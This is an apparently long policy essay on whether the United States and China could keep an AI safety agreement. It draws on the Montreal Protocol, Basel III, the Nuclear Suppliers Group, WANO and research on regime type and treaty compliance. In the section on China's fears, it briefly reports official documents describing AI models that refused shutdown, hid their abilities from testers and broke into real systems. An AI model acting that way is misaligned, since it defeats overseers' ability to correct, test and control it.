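Within weeks of their paper's publication in May 2018, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had pointed to eight factories in China, according to UN Environment (2018). A year later Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, confirmed the region using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which regularly receive polluted air from eastern China. Eastern China accounted for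 at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to *Emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas are back on the decline* (2021) by CIRES, a research institute in Colorado. Nobody has located the source of the rest, because the monitoring stations don't cover the whole world.

Scientists therefore took about five years to detect the violation and six to confirm where most of it came from. The instruments recorded the change from the beginning, but scientists needed several years of readings to rule out a natural fluctuation.

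Chinese enforcement had caught very little of this. From 2010 to mid-2018 the authorities handled 14 CFC-11 cases and seized 84 tonnes, China Daily reports, while eastern China's emissions rose by roughly 7,000 tonnes a year. The first checks after the exposure found little more. The Chinese embassy replied to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production* campaign that inspectors had visited 19 foam companies, found CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six, and that they had also uncovered two producers.

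The Chinese government then did a lot more to enforce the rules. It inspected 1,172 companies in 2018, according to its website Gov.cn. In June 2019 it began continuous supervision of all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. China's report to the other members, available from UNEP, says it had sent 320 people to these plants by the end of September, in seven rounds of two weeks each.

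NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American government's oceanic and atmospheric agency, gives emissions before, during and after the violation, here in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year:

| Period | Whole world | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. The crackdown probably did not cause all of that drop. NOAA dates the decline in eastern China's production to 2017–2018, so some of it may have come before the first paper. The violation also left between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, which will leak slowly. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes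 of carbon tetrachloride a year. That chemical also has legal uses, so the emissions do not prove that anyone is making CFC-11 again, but they are a reason to keep measuring.

The evidence suggests that factories broke Chinese law to save money, and there is no sign that the central government decided on this. A government can join an agreement in good faith and still lose track of companies in its provinces. If the central government wants to monitor AI developers, it should find a handful of large ones easier to watch than hundreds of foam makers.

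### The Basel Committee

In 1974 central bankers and supervisors from the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, created a committee in Basel, Switzerland, to coordinate bank supervision. Its best-known standards concern capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The standards have no legal force themselves. Members agree on them by consensus, and each then writes them into its own law.

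After the financial crisis of 2008, the leaders of the G20 countries called on the bodies that set financial standards to review their membership. In March 2009 the Basel Committee (2009) invited China, Russia, India, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Australia to join. In June the Basel Committee (2009) added Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Singapore and four others. The new members joined on equal terms, in time to help write the next standard, Basel III. The committee now has 28 member jurisdictions, which hold 90% of the world's banking assets.

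The Chinese government went further than Basel III required. *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* (Knaack, 2017) reports that Basel III required banks to hold the safest kind of capital equal to 7% of their risk-adjusted assets, while China required 7.5%, or 8.5% for banks its authorities considered important to the whole financial system. China also set a 2016 deadline for full compliance, two years ahead of everyone else.

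The committee checks its members through peer assessments. A team of experts compares a member's rules with the standard, talks to its officials and some of its banks, and grades up to 14 components on a four-point scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". It then gives an overall grade, which the committee publishes. The first full assessments of capital rules produced these results:

| Member and year | Overall grade | Compliant | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant | Non-compliant |
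|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2013 | Compliant | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| United States, 2014 | Largely compliant | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| European Union, 2014 | Materially non-compliant | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

China's grade partly reflects corrections it made during the review. According to *China's implementation of Basel III* (2013), its regulator issued four new documents to fix problems that the assessors had found. *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014) reports that the American shortcomings were in the rules on securitisation and market risk. In *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), the committee objected mainly to an exemption for certain derivatives and to how European banks could measure the risk of loans to companies and governments. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* notes that every other member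 assessed by then except the United States had received the top grade. The gap was narrower when the Basel Committee (2017) assessed rules on how much cash banks keep available. It found China and the United States compliant and the EU largely compliant.

These grades measure only what the written rules require. The assessors do not consider how well a country supervises its banks or whether the banks have enough capital. An American regulator told Knaack that everyone he knew was very sceptical of Chinese figures on bad loans. Lending also moved from banks to less regulated companies, which provided 30% of new Chinese credit in 2013, up from 23% the year before. Basel III does not cover that lending, so China could earn the best grade while risk grew outside its banks.

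China could comply easily because the government had already put new capital into its largest banks and sold shares in them. Chinese banks met all the new capital requirements by September 2012. They also stood to gain from complying. In 2011 the Federal Reserve blocked the Chinese bank ICBC from buying the American branches of a Hong Kong bank. It approved the purchase in 2012, at about the time China issued its strict rules. The timing does not prove that the rules changed the decision, but Knaack's interviews with regulators support the idea that Chinese banks and officials wanted a better reputation abroad.

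Some Chinese officials also wanted the standard for domestic reasons. *Why Has Basel III Become Hard Law for China*, by the legal scholar Chao Xi (2016), argues that the banking regulator lacked authority over powerful state-owned banks and gained some by citing China's international commitments. An official in Beijing who wants stricter testing of AI models could use a common standard in the same way. But the Chinese government showed little interest in international rules on lending outside the banks, where Knaack thinks compliance would have cost a lot and done little for the country's reputation. By that reasoning, China would be more likely to accept common tests for AI models than a limit on how fast it can develop them.

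Russia has remained a member of the Basel Committee, but the checks on it have stopped. The Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* page still lists Russia as a member, but the only assessment date it shows for Russia is March 2016. Every other member has been assessed at least once since 2018. Russia is also missing from the *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions*, which runs to 2030.

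### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London to keep this from happening again. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The Soviet Union was a founder because it and the United States both wanted as few nuclear-armed countries as possible, despite their other disagreements.

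The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 27 members by its first formal plenary in 1992, according to *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2016), from the Indian think tank IDSA. That year it tightened its main rule so that a member may supply a reactor only if the buyer accepts international inspection of all its nuclear facilities, including those it built itself. The rule exempts the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Pakistan is not one of them and does not open all its facilities to inspection.

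China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004 (Lucas, *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Every member must consent to an admission, so the existing members could ask China for promises first. China already had contracts for two power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, and the group allowed those to continue. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports, citing people who were there, that China said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more reactors.

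In March 2010, at a trade exhibition in Beijing, Hibbs found a display panel that listed two more Chashma reactors among a Chinese state company's future projects. When several governments asked for an explanation at that year's meeting, Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that their exports followed the rules. China argued that an agreement from before 2004 covered the new reactors. The Arms Control Association, in a report quoted by NDTV, replied that members had widely understood the exemption to cover only the first two. World Politics Review's *Understanding U.S. Policy on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal* calls the sale a direct contravention of China's commitments, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed to inspect the new reactors themselves.

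The other members never agreed on a response. The group has no inspectors and no penalties, and because it decides by consensus, China could have blocked any criticism of itself. China went ahead, and a senior official later confirmed that it was involved in as many as six nuclear power projects in Pakistan, according to IDSA.

The United States had already weakened the same rule. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India, which also has nuclear weapons and keeps some facilities closed to inspectors. China accepted this but made clear it wanted equal treatment for others, and Hibbs writes that the exemption changed everything for China and Pakistan. Both powers made an exception for a friendly country, although the United States asked the group's permission and China did not. An AI agreement could weaken in the same way if Washington excused a favoured company or Gulf ally from a test.

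### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl damaged confidence in nuclear power even in countries with no connection to the Soviet plant. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which applies worldwide the model American utilities adopted after Three Mile Island. Its members are the companies and state bodies that run the plants, so governments did not have to negotiate a treaty. An operator only had to sign the charter and agree to share its experience.

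The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) opened regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow. The Moscow centre served operators of Soviet-designed reactors, so they dealt first with colleagues who knew the same equipment and mostly spoke the same language. More than 1,000 engineers from the Soviet Union and its successor states visited Western plants in the years after 1989, and Western engineers visited theirs. Nearly every operator of a commercial nuclear plant now belongs to WANO, including those in Russia and China.

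In a WANO peer review, engineers from other operators spend a few weeks at a plant, watch the staff at work and report what they would improve. The reviews began in the early 1990s as a voluntary service. The reports are confidential, like those of INPO, the American utilities' institute. A strong regulator backs INPO, but WANO lacks that support in some countries, so its influence depends on how seriously each operator and its government take the findings.

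Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima plant, was a member of WANO when a tsunami caused meltdowns there in 2011. WANO's reviews had focused on how staff ran a plant and less on whether its design could survive such an event. Members then agreed that WANO would also review design and emergency planning, and would review each plant at least every four years. Performance has improved in many countries since 1989, but WANO's contribution is as hard to measure as INPO's.

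### What new members gained

Only the Montreal Protocol penalised outsiders as Nordhaus's climate club would, and it also offered funding. Participants in the other agreements had different incentives. Chinese banks wanted permission to open branches abroad. Soviet engineers gained access to Western experience, and Western operators gained some protection against another Chernobyl. Joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave China standing as a responsible exporter and a veto over the group's decisions.

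American developers could offer their Chinese competitors something like what ICBC wanted. A Chinese model that passed a common test might qualify for use by American banks, hospitals or government contractors that now avoid it. The offer would leave the chip controls in place and give Chinese companies a commercial reason to open their models to outside testers. It would appeal most to companies that want foreign customers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, and hardly at all to a military laboratory. American officials would also have to trust the company's handling of data, and a safety test cannot establish whether they should.

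The ozone treaty's grace period would be harder to copy. It makes sense when a late country adds a little more gas to the air, but giving a developer ten years to secure a dangerous model would defeat the purpose. Financial aid is more promising for countries without frontier developers. A fund could pay for testing laboratories in India or Kenya, much as the ozone fund paid for new refrigerator factories.

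### Whether wider membership weakened the rules

Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme implies that a group that decides by consensus should adopt weaker rules as it admits more varied countries. In all four cases, the written rules became stronger instead.

| Agreement | Early rule | Later rule | Probable main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Halve the use of five CFCs | End the use of nearly 100 chemicals, with some exceptions | Stronger evidence of damage, and affordable substitutes |
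| Basel Committee | Best-quality capital of 2% of risk-adjusted assets | 7% | The 2008 financial crisis |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Inspection of what a member exports | Inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities | The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 |
| WANO | Voluntary exchanges and reviews | A review at least every four years | Fukushima |

Most of the stricter rules followed an accident or an unpleasant discovery, so they are better evidence of the effect of a shock than of the effect of new members. We don't know how strict the rules would have become in a smaller group, and the nuclear suppliers adopted their strictest rule 12 years before China joined. But the record shows that a varied group can still agree on tougher rules when all its members feel threatened.

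The agreements weakened through exceptions and poor enforcement, which are harder to see than changes to the written rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule remains in force, but China has built more reactors in Pakistan and India has an exemption. The Basel Committee's members have kept their banking standard, but some do not follow all of it.

These agreements also lasted long enough to become well known, so they make such cooperation look more successful than it usually is. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, has done worse. Its decisions require consensus, and Russia has been a member since it was founded in 1996. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many proposed updates to the common list of restricted goods. The United States and its allies have responded by agreeing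 on some new controls among themselves, including on chipmaking equipment. A coalition for AI could avoid this problem by letting members adopt new tests by a large majority, or by letting a smaller group go ahead without the rest. However, China would be less willing to join without a veto.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

All four agreements cover technologies that change slowly. The Basel Committee was 35 years old when it admitted China, and members then had until the end of 2018 to phase in a 2010 standard. If a violation in AI took five years to detect, one discovered in December 2026 would date from before ChatGPT existed.

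The late discovery of CFC-11 emissions did limited damage because ozone loss builds up gradually. Five years of illegal emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year come to 65,000 tonnes, less than a fifth of global emissions in the peak year of the late 1980s. NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere if emissions stay down. A developer that secretly trained a dangerous AI model could do its worst damage in weeks, before anyone could check a first detection against a second measurement.

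Governments also gave up little military strength. No army depended on CFCs or on a particular capital ratio, and WANO covers only civilian power plants. The nuclear suppliers promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, but they did not limit the founders' own arsenals. A limit on the pace of AI would restrict a technology that the United States and China both expect to need for their armed forces, so arms-control treaties are a better guide to how hard it would be to agree on one.

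CFC makers could also switch to selling replacement chemicals, but a government that agrees to slow down AI has no safer substitute with the same economic and military advantages.

Cheating on AI rules is also harder to detect from outside a country. CFC-11 spread around the world, so scientists in Hawaii could measure it without China's permission. Training an AI model releases no such trace. A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity and is visible from space, but satellite images don't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Even for CFC-11, the air samples only narrowed the search to two provinces, and investigators and journalists had to find the factories on the ground.

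## Whether a government's political system affects its reliability as a partner

Outsiders can see so little of AI development that an agreement would depend partly on what each government reports about its own companies. One argument for starting with democracies is that they find it harder to cheat. Critics answer that China fears the same dangers and would have its own reasons to comply. How easily a government can cheat is a separate question from whether it fears these dangers. A government that fears them may still cheat because it expects its rival to, and an honest government may not think them serious enough to sign an agreement.

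### China's rules for AI

China regulates public AI services more closely than the American federal government does. Its interim rules, in force since August 2023, require companies to assess the safety of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to register them, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The rules also require providers to respect "core socialist values". By 31 October 2026 companies had registered 1,245 services nationally, and local offices had registered another 955 applications built on registered models, according to the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

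A technical standard from early 2024 sets the tests a company must run first. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and invasion of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must answer 90% acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

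Few Western safety frameworks have a failing score as clear as the Chinese test's. But the test mostly measures the content of a chatbot's answers to the public, so a model could pass it and still be very useful to a skilled hacker. Companies also do not have to register models they use only internally.

| Rule | Legal force | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Safety assessment and registration of public services, control of content |
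| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Visible labels on AI-generated content, and hidden ones in the file |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Ethics committees that review AI projects |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidelines, with mandatory standards planned for high-risk sectors | Ways to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Advice | Recommended measures against a long list of risks |
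| National AI law | In preparation | Undecided |

The newer rules deal more directly with the dangers that worry Amodei. The policy on agents lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and leaves final decisions to users, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In healthcare and public safety, companies will have to file their agents with the government and recall faulty ones. The same policy aims for a 70% adoption rate for agents across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Officials are therefore promoting the technology while they write the rules for it.

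### What Beijing fears

In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that the Chinese government worries more about political and social stability than about losing control of AI. Its leaders fear fake videos of politicians, chatbots that contradict the Communist Party's position on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence on AI, and a mass movement that could topple the Party. They and the founders of Chinese AI companies rarely describe AI as a threat to human existence.

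Chan traces this to different expectations about recursive self-improvement. American developers think it could soon escape human control. Chinese developers are working on it too, but they have fewer chips and progress more slowly, so they consider that risk a long way off. He asks why China would slow down for a crisis it does not expect.

He also sees limited signs of change, mainly on cybersecurity. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Chinese officials worried that adversaries could use such models against China. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Fear of American cyberweapons could equally lead Beijing to an agreement or to a faster programme of its own.

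China's official language about losing control of AI has also grown stronger every year. In 2024 a government-guided safety framework said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The latest version, the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke into real systems. It also makes promoting innovation its first priority and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety.

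The best evidence against Chan's view appeared on 16 November, two months after his article, when the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on global AI governance. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

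The warning takes up only a small part of a long essay that also attacks export controls and "club-style" groups of countries. The essay does not call for a slowdown. It recommends that governments first build trust through less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. An official who thought the danger was a year away would probably not begin with these projects.

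A statement by China's planning agency on 3 November matters more in practice. Wang Ruomeng, a senior official there, said the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods to ease the burden. Unlike registration, rules for the whole life cycle could also cover models that a company never offers to the public. But the cabinet first put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and China still does not have one. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that when the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, it added an article on AI to the chapter about what the state should support and promote.

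Chan's account therefore still fits the current rules, but it may not fit future ones. His belief that Chinese developers expect no early takeoff may also be quickly going out of date, since jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu (Z.ai) now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Chan also compares Chinese leaders with American executives, whereas an agreement would be between governments. Judging by official documents, the Chinese government now takes loss of control more seriously than the White House does, and President Trump has dismissed such fears.

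### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments through an industry alliance linked to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the text closely followed the promises other developers had made in Seoul, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second, slightly broader round in July 2025. A reader commented below the article that the "second round" was only a work plan that nobody had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had implemented the first one. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence is little evidence of its intentions. The disclosures are also weak evidence, as a company's own account of its compliance would be in any country.

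The most detailed Chinese plan for managing frontier risks is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety research group. The two organizations also tested Chinese and foreign models for these risks. The lab used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Sharing software has little political significance, but it lets researchers in both countries repeat each other's tests.

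China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes looks weaker. The China AI Safety and Development Association has eminent leaders, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, but in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. Elmgren and colleagues concluded that it mainly represented China in international discussions.

Chinese companies seem to have done more since then. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from September and October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Their overall record is still poor, but so are the records of some Western companies. The Future of Life Institute's summer index gave failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral). A country's political system is therefore a bad guide to how carefully a company behaves.

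### Whether voters make governments keep their promises

Political scientists have argued for three decades about whether democracies make more believable promises. The debate began with a 1994 article by James Fearon, which presents a mathematical model and no data. In the model, two governments in a crisis can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down after making threats suffers political damage at home, and the damage grows with each escalation. Fearon called this an audience cost. Voters can remove a leader who bluffs, so democratic leaders should bluff less and other governments should take their threats more seriously.

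Michael Tomz tested part of this in a 2007 survey experiment. He gave Americans a story about an invasion abroad. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. That is a substantial penalty, although survey respondents risk nothing and a real president could offer excuses.

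Brett Ashley Leeds extended the reasoning from threats to cooperation in 1999. In her model, democratic leaders make firmer promises because they are accountable to voters and find it hard to change policy quickly. Using data from 1953 to 1978, she found that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more than mixed pairs did. If this pattern holds for AI, the pair that matters most, the United States and China, is of the type that cooperates least.

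Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that many autocrats have audiences too. A general or a senior party official can help to remove a leader who embarrasses the country. This risk makes the leader's threats more credible if the elites can act together and foreigners can see that they might. In data on military disputes since 1946, she found that countries threatened by single-party states responded with force or threats of their own no more often than those threatened by democracies. Countries threatened by personal dictatorships, where the leader controls the people who might remove him, did so more often.

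Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out in 2012 that many of the disputes in this kind of data contained no real threat. When they instead used a set of explicit demands backed by force, they found no advantage for democracies. Their criticism weakens the evidence for both Fearon's claim and Weeks's comparison.

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch went further in 2004 and argued that democracies may be less reliable allies, because elections replace leaders and voters who liked an alliance in peacetime may not want to fight for it. Using records of alliances and wars going back to 1816, they found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. In 2009, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied alliances between 1919 and 1989 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that autocracies became more likely to break an alliance early when a new leader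 with a different base of support took office, but democracies did not.

The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because most governments keep most of their alliance promises. Leeds and two colleagues calculated in 2000 that allies honoured their commitments about three quarters of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. A government's political system may raise or lower that rate, but it does not distinguish states that keep their promises from states that break them.

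Differences among autocracies may be just as important. In 2014 Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez used millions of machine-coded news events from 1990 to 2004 to measure how often governments cooperated. Single-party states cooperated more than personal dictatorships or military regimes. That result favours China, at least as it was then. In 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms, and Xi has since removed many senior officials and generals. The more he controls the people who could punish him, the less the favourable findings about single-party states apply to China.

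None of these studies measured compliance with technical safety rules. A closer comparison is Beth Simmons's research, published in 2000, on countries that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade. Respect for the rule of law predicted which countries kept the promise, while free elections by themselves did not. Independent courts may therefore be a better sign of a partner's reliability than elections.

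All such statistics are also biased, because researchers can count only discovered violations and closed states are better at hiding theirs. The data probably make autocracies look more reliable than they are.

### Promises that ask for little

A perfect compliance record can also mean that the agreement was easy to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in 1996 against scholars who had concluded from high compliance rates that treaties rarely need penalties. They defined an agreement's depth as how much it changes what a government would otherwise have done. Governments have more to gain by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger penalties.

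Suppose a government plans to spend three months testing each new model. If a treaty required three months, the government would comply whether or not it was honest. If the treaty required nine months, complying would delay each model by six months, so the government's behaviour would provide some evidence of its honesty.

China's record fits this argument. The Basel Committee gave China good grades for rules that its banks already met, but when the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked China to make a real sacrifice, China built the Pakistani reactors anyway.

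Most of what American and Chinese officials have agreed on AI so far requires little of either government. Keeping an incident hotline open requires almost no sacrifice, so it would be poor evidence that either government would respect a limit on AI training.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The worst known case of cheating on an arms agreement involved a single-party state, the Soviet Union. It helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed for a civilian drug business. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

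In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American officials suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear abroad only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

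Weeks's theory does little to explain this case. Senior Soviet officials could have punished their leader for breaking the treaty, but they had approved the programme. An audience protects an agreement only if it wants the agreement kept. The case also fits the argument about depth. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required it to give up little, whereas the Soviet military wanted these weapons.

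Democracies can do questionable secret work too. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed American projects that included a CIA copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called the research defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention. The work was tiny compared with Biopreparat, and reporters exposed it within about four years.

### The American withdrawal from the Iran agreement

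In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal anyway on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade.

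Audience costs, the domestic backlash leaders face for breaking their own promises, did little to stop Donald Trump from leaving the Iran nuclear deal. About 63% of Americans in a CNN poll opposed leaving, but Trump had promised during his campaign to leave, so his own supporters would have punished him for staying. Trump was also breaking Barack Obama's promise rather than his own. Obama had never submitted the agreement to the Senate, where he lacked the votes to ratify it as a treaty.

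A new US president could easily abandon an AI agreement. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report large training runs. The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement twice. If there were a 20% chance in each four-year term that the president would abandon an AI agreement, its chance of surviving three terms would be about 51%.

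But the American exit was public, so Iran could respond at once, while the Soviet violation stayed hidden as the other parties complied. A hidden violation would be more dangerous in AI, because a rival could build a decisive system before anyone reacted. An open withdrawal would do harm mainly by making the next promise harder to believe. An American promise would be firmer if Congress wrote it into law, and a Chinese one would need more technical checks to reduce the need for trust.

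### Auditors, courts and whistleblowers

The stronger case for caution about China is that somebody inside the country who discovers a violation might be unable to disclose it if the government was involved. American evaluators worry about their independence from companies, while Chinese evaluators may be independent of companies but are not independent of the state. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry. Chinese companies register with it for safety assessments, and it then issues certificates and publishes the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). It could fail an Alibaba model, but it could hardly announce that the ministry had secretly excused Alibaba from the test.

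A company that disagrees with the government also has fewer options in China than in the United States. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow uses such as domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic sued. A Chinese developer could not realistically challenge the People's Liberation Army this way. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2017 the country's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western ideal. A law passed that year requires every organisation to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

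Political systems also differ in how they treat whistleblowers. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer who saw a Chinese model escape its developer's control would know about his case and might stay silent. American companies also discourage criticism. In 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that they had risked losing their shares unless they signed agreements never to disparage the company. But they could tell reporters about the agreements, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

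These protections work best against a company that cheats on its own government. If the Chinese government sincerely wanted an agreement and a Chinese developer broke it, the police could search the developer's offices the same day. The protections that China lacks matter most when the government itself wants to cheat, as in the Soviet case. The CFC-11 evidence therefore offers little reassurance about government cheating, because in that case factories seem to have deceived the authorities.

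American companies are not fully independent of their government. The export controls that the Trump administration imposed in June forced Anthropic to disable two of its models entirely, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. In January, Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies should use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to suspect that a safety inspector from such a company would have aims other than safety.

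### How quickly the state can act

A government with few legal restraints can also impose a good rule quickly. On 30 August 2021 the Chinese authorities limited under-18s to three hours of online games a week, and the limit took effect two days later. By contrast, almost two years passed in California between the introduction of its first major frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed, and the day a weaker law took effect. If China's leaders decided that a type of training run was too dangerous, they could probably stop it at every large Chinese company within days.

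China moved just as quickly on AI with its draft export controls of October 2026. They cover 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and would restrict some exports of the largest and highest-ranked models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to keep AI under human control, though the rules would also give Beijing commercial leverage and exempt open-source technology already in the public domain. Officials were still inviting comments on the draft when they ordered exporters to start registering immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no earlier revision of the list had come with a registration system.

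A government that can impose rules quickly can also drop them quickly. In December 2022, China abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks, with little preparation. If the Chinese government dropped a limit on AI, no court or legislature would make it explain why, and other governments might not find out if it did so secretly.

How quickly a government can act also depends on whether someone is clearly in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that no single American agency clearly controls model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem, with several ministries, security agencies and the military involved. An order from Xi would quickly settle a dispute among these Chinese bodies, but competing officials would still handle the routine monitoring of developers.

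### Evidence that could settle the question

China's planned AI law should show how much its leaders fear losing control. If it requires companies to test unreleased models for dangerous autonomy or help with biological weapons, and punishes those that fail, Chan's account will be out of date. If it mainly extends the existing rules on content and registration, he will have been right about Beijing's priorities. It would be an even better sign if the government withdrew a popular Chinese model for a nonpolitical reason, since it would have to give something up to do so.

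Honesty is harder to test. A useful test would be a serious incident that foreign researchers could detect on their own but had not yet announced. If Chinese officials reported it first through the new hotline, they would show that they disclose bad news even when they might have been able to hide it. American officials should face the same test, particularly for incidents inside companies with military contracts.

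Researchers could also compare agreements that required equally large sacrifices from democracies and autocracies, and count secret violations separately from open withdrawals. Opened archives and defectors' accounts would help them count cheating that nobody noticed at the time. The next American president takes office in January 2029, and what happens to the accord and the hotline after that will directly test whether American promises on AI can outlast the president who made them.

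## Whether compliance can be checked across borders

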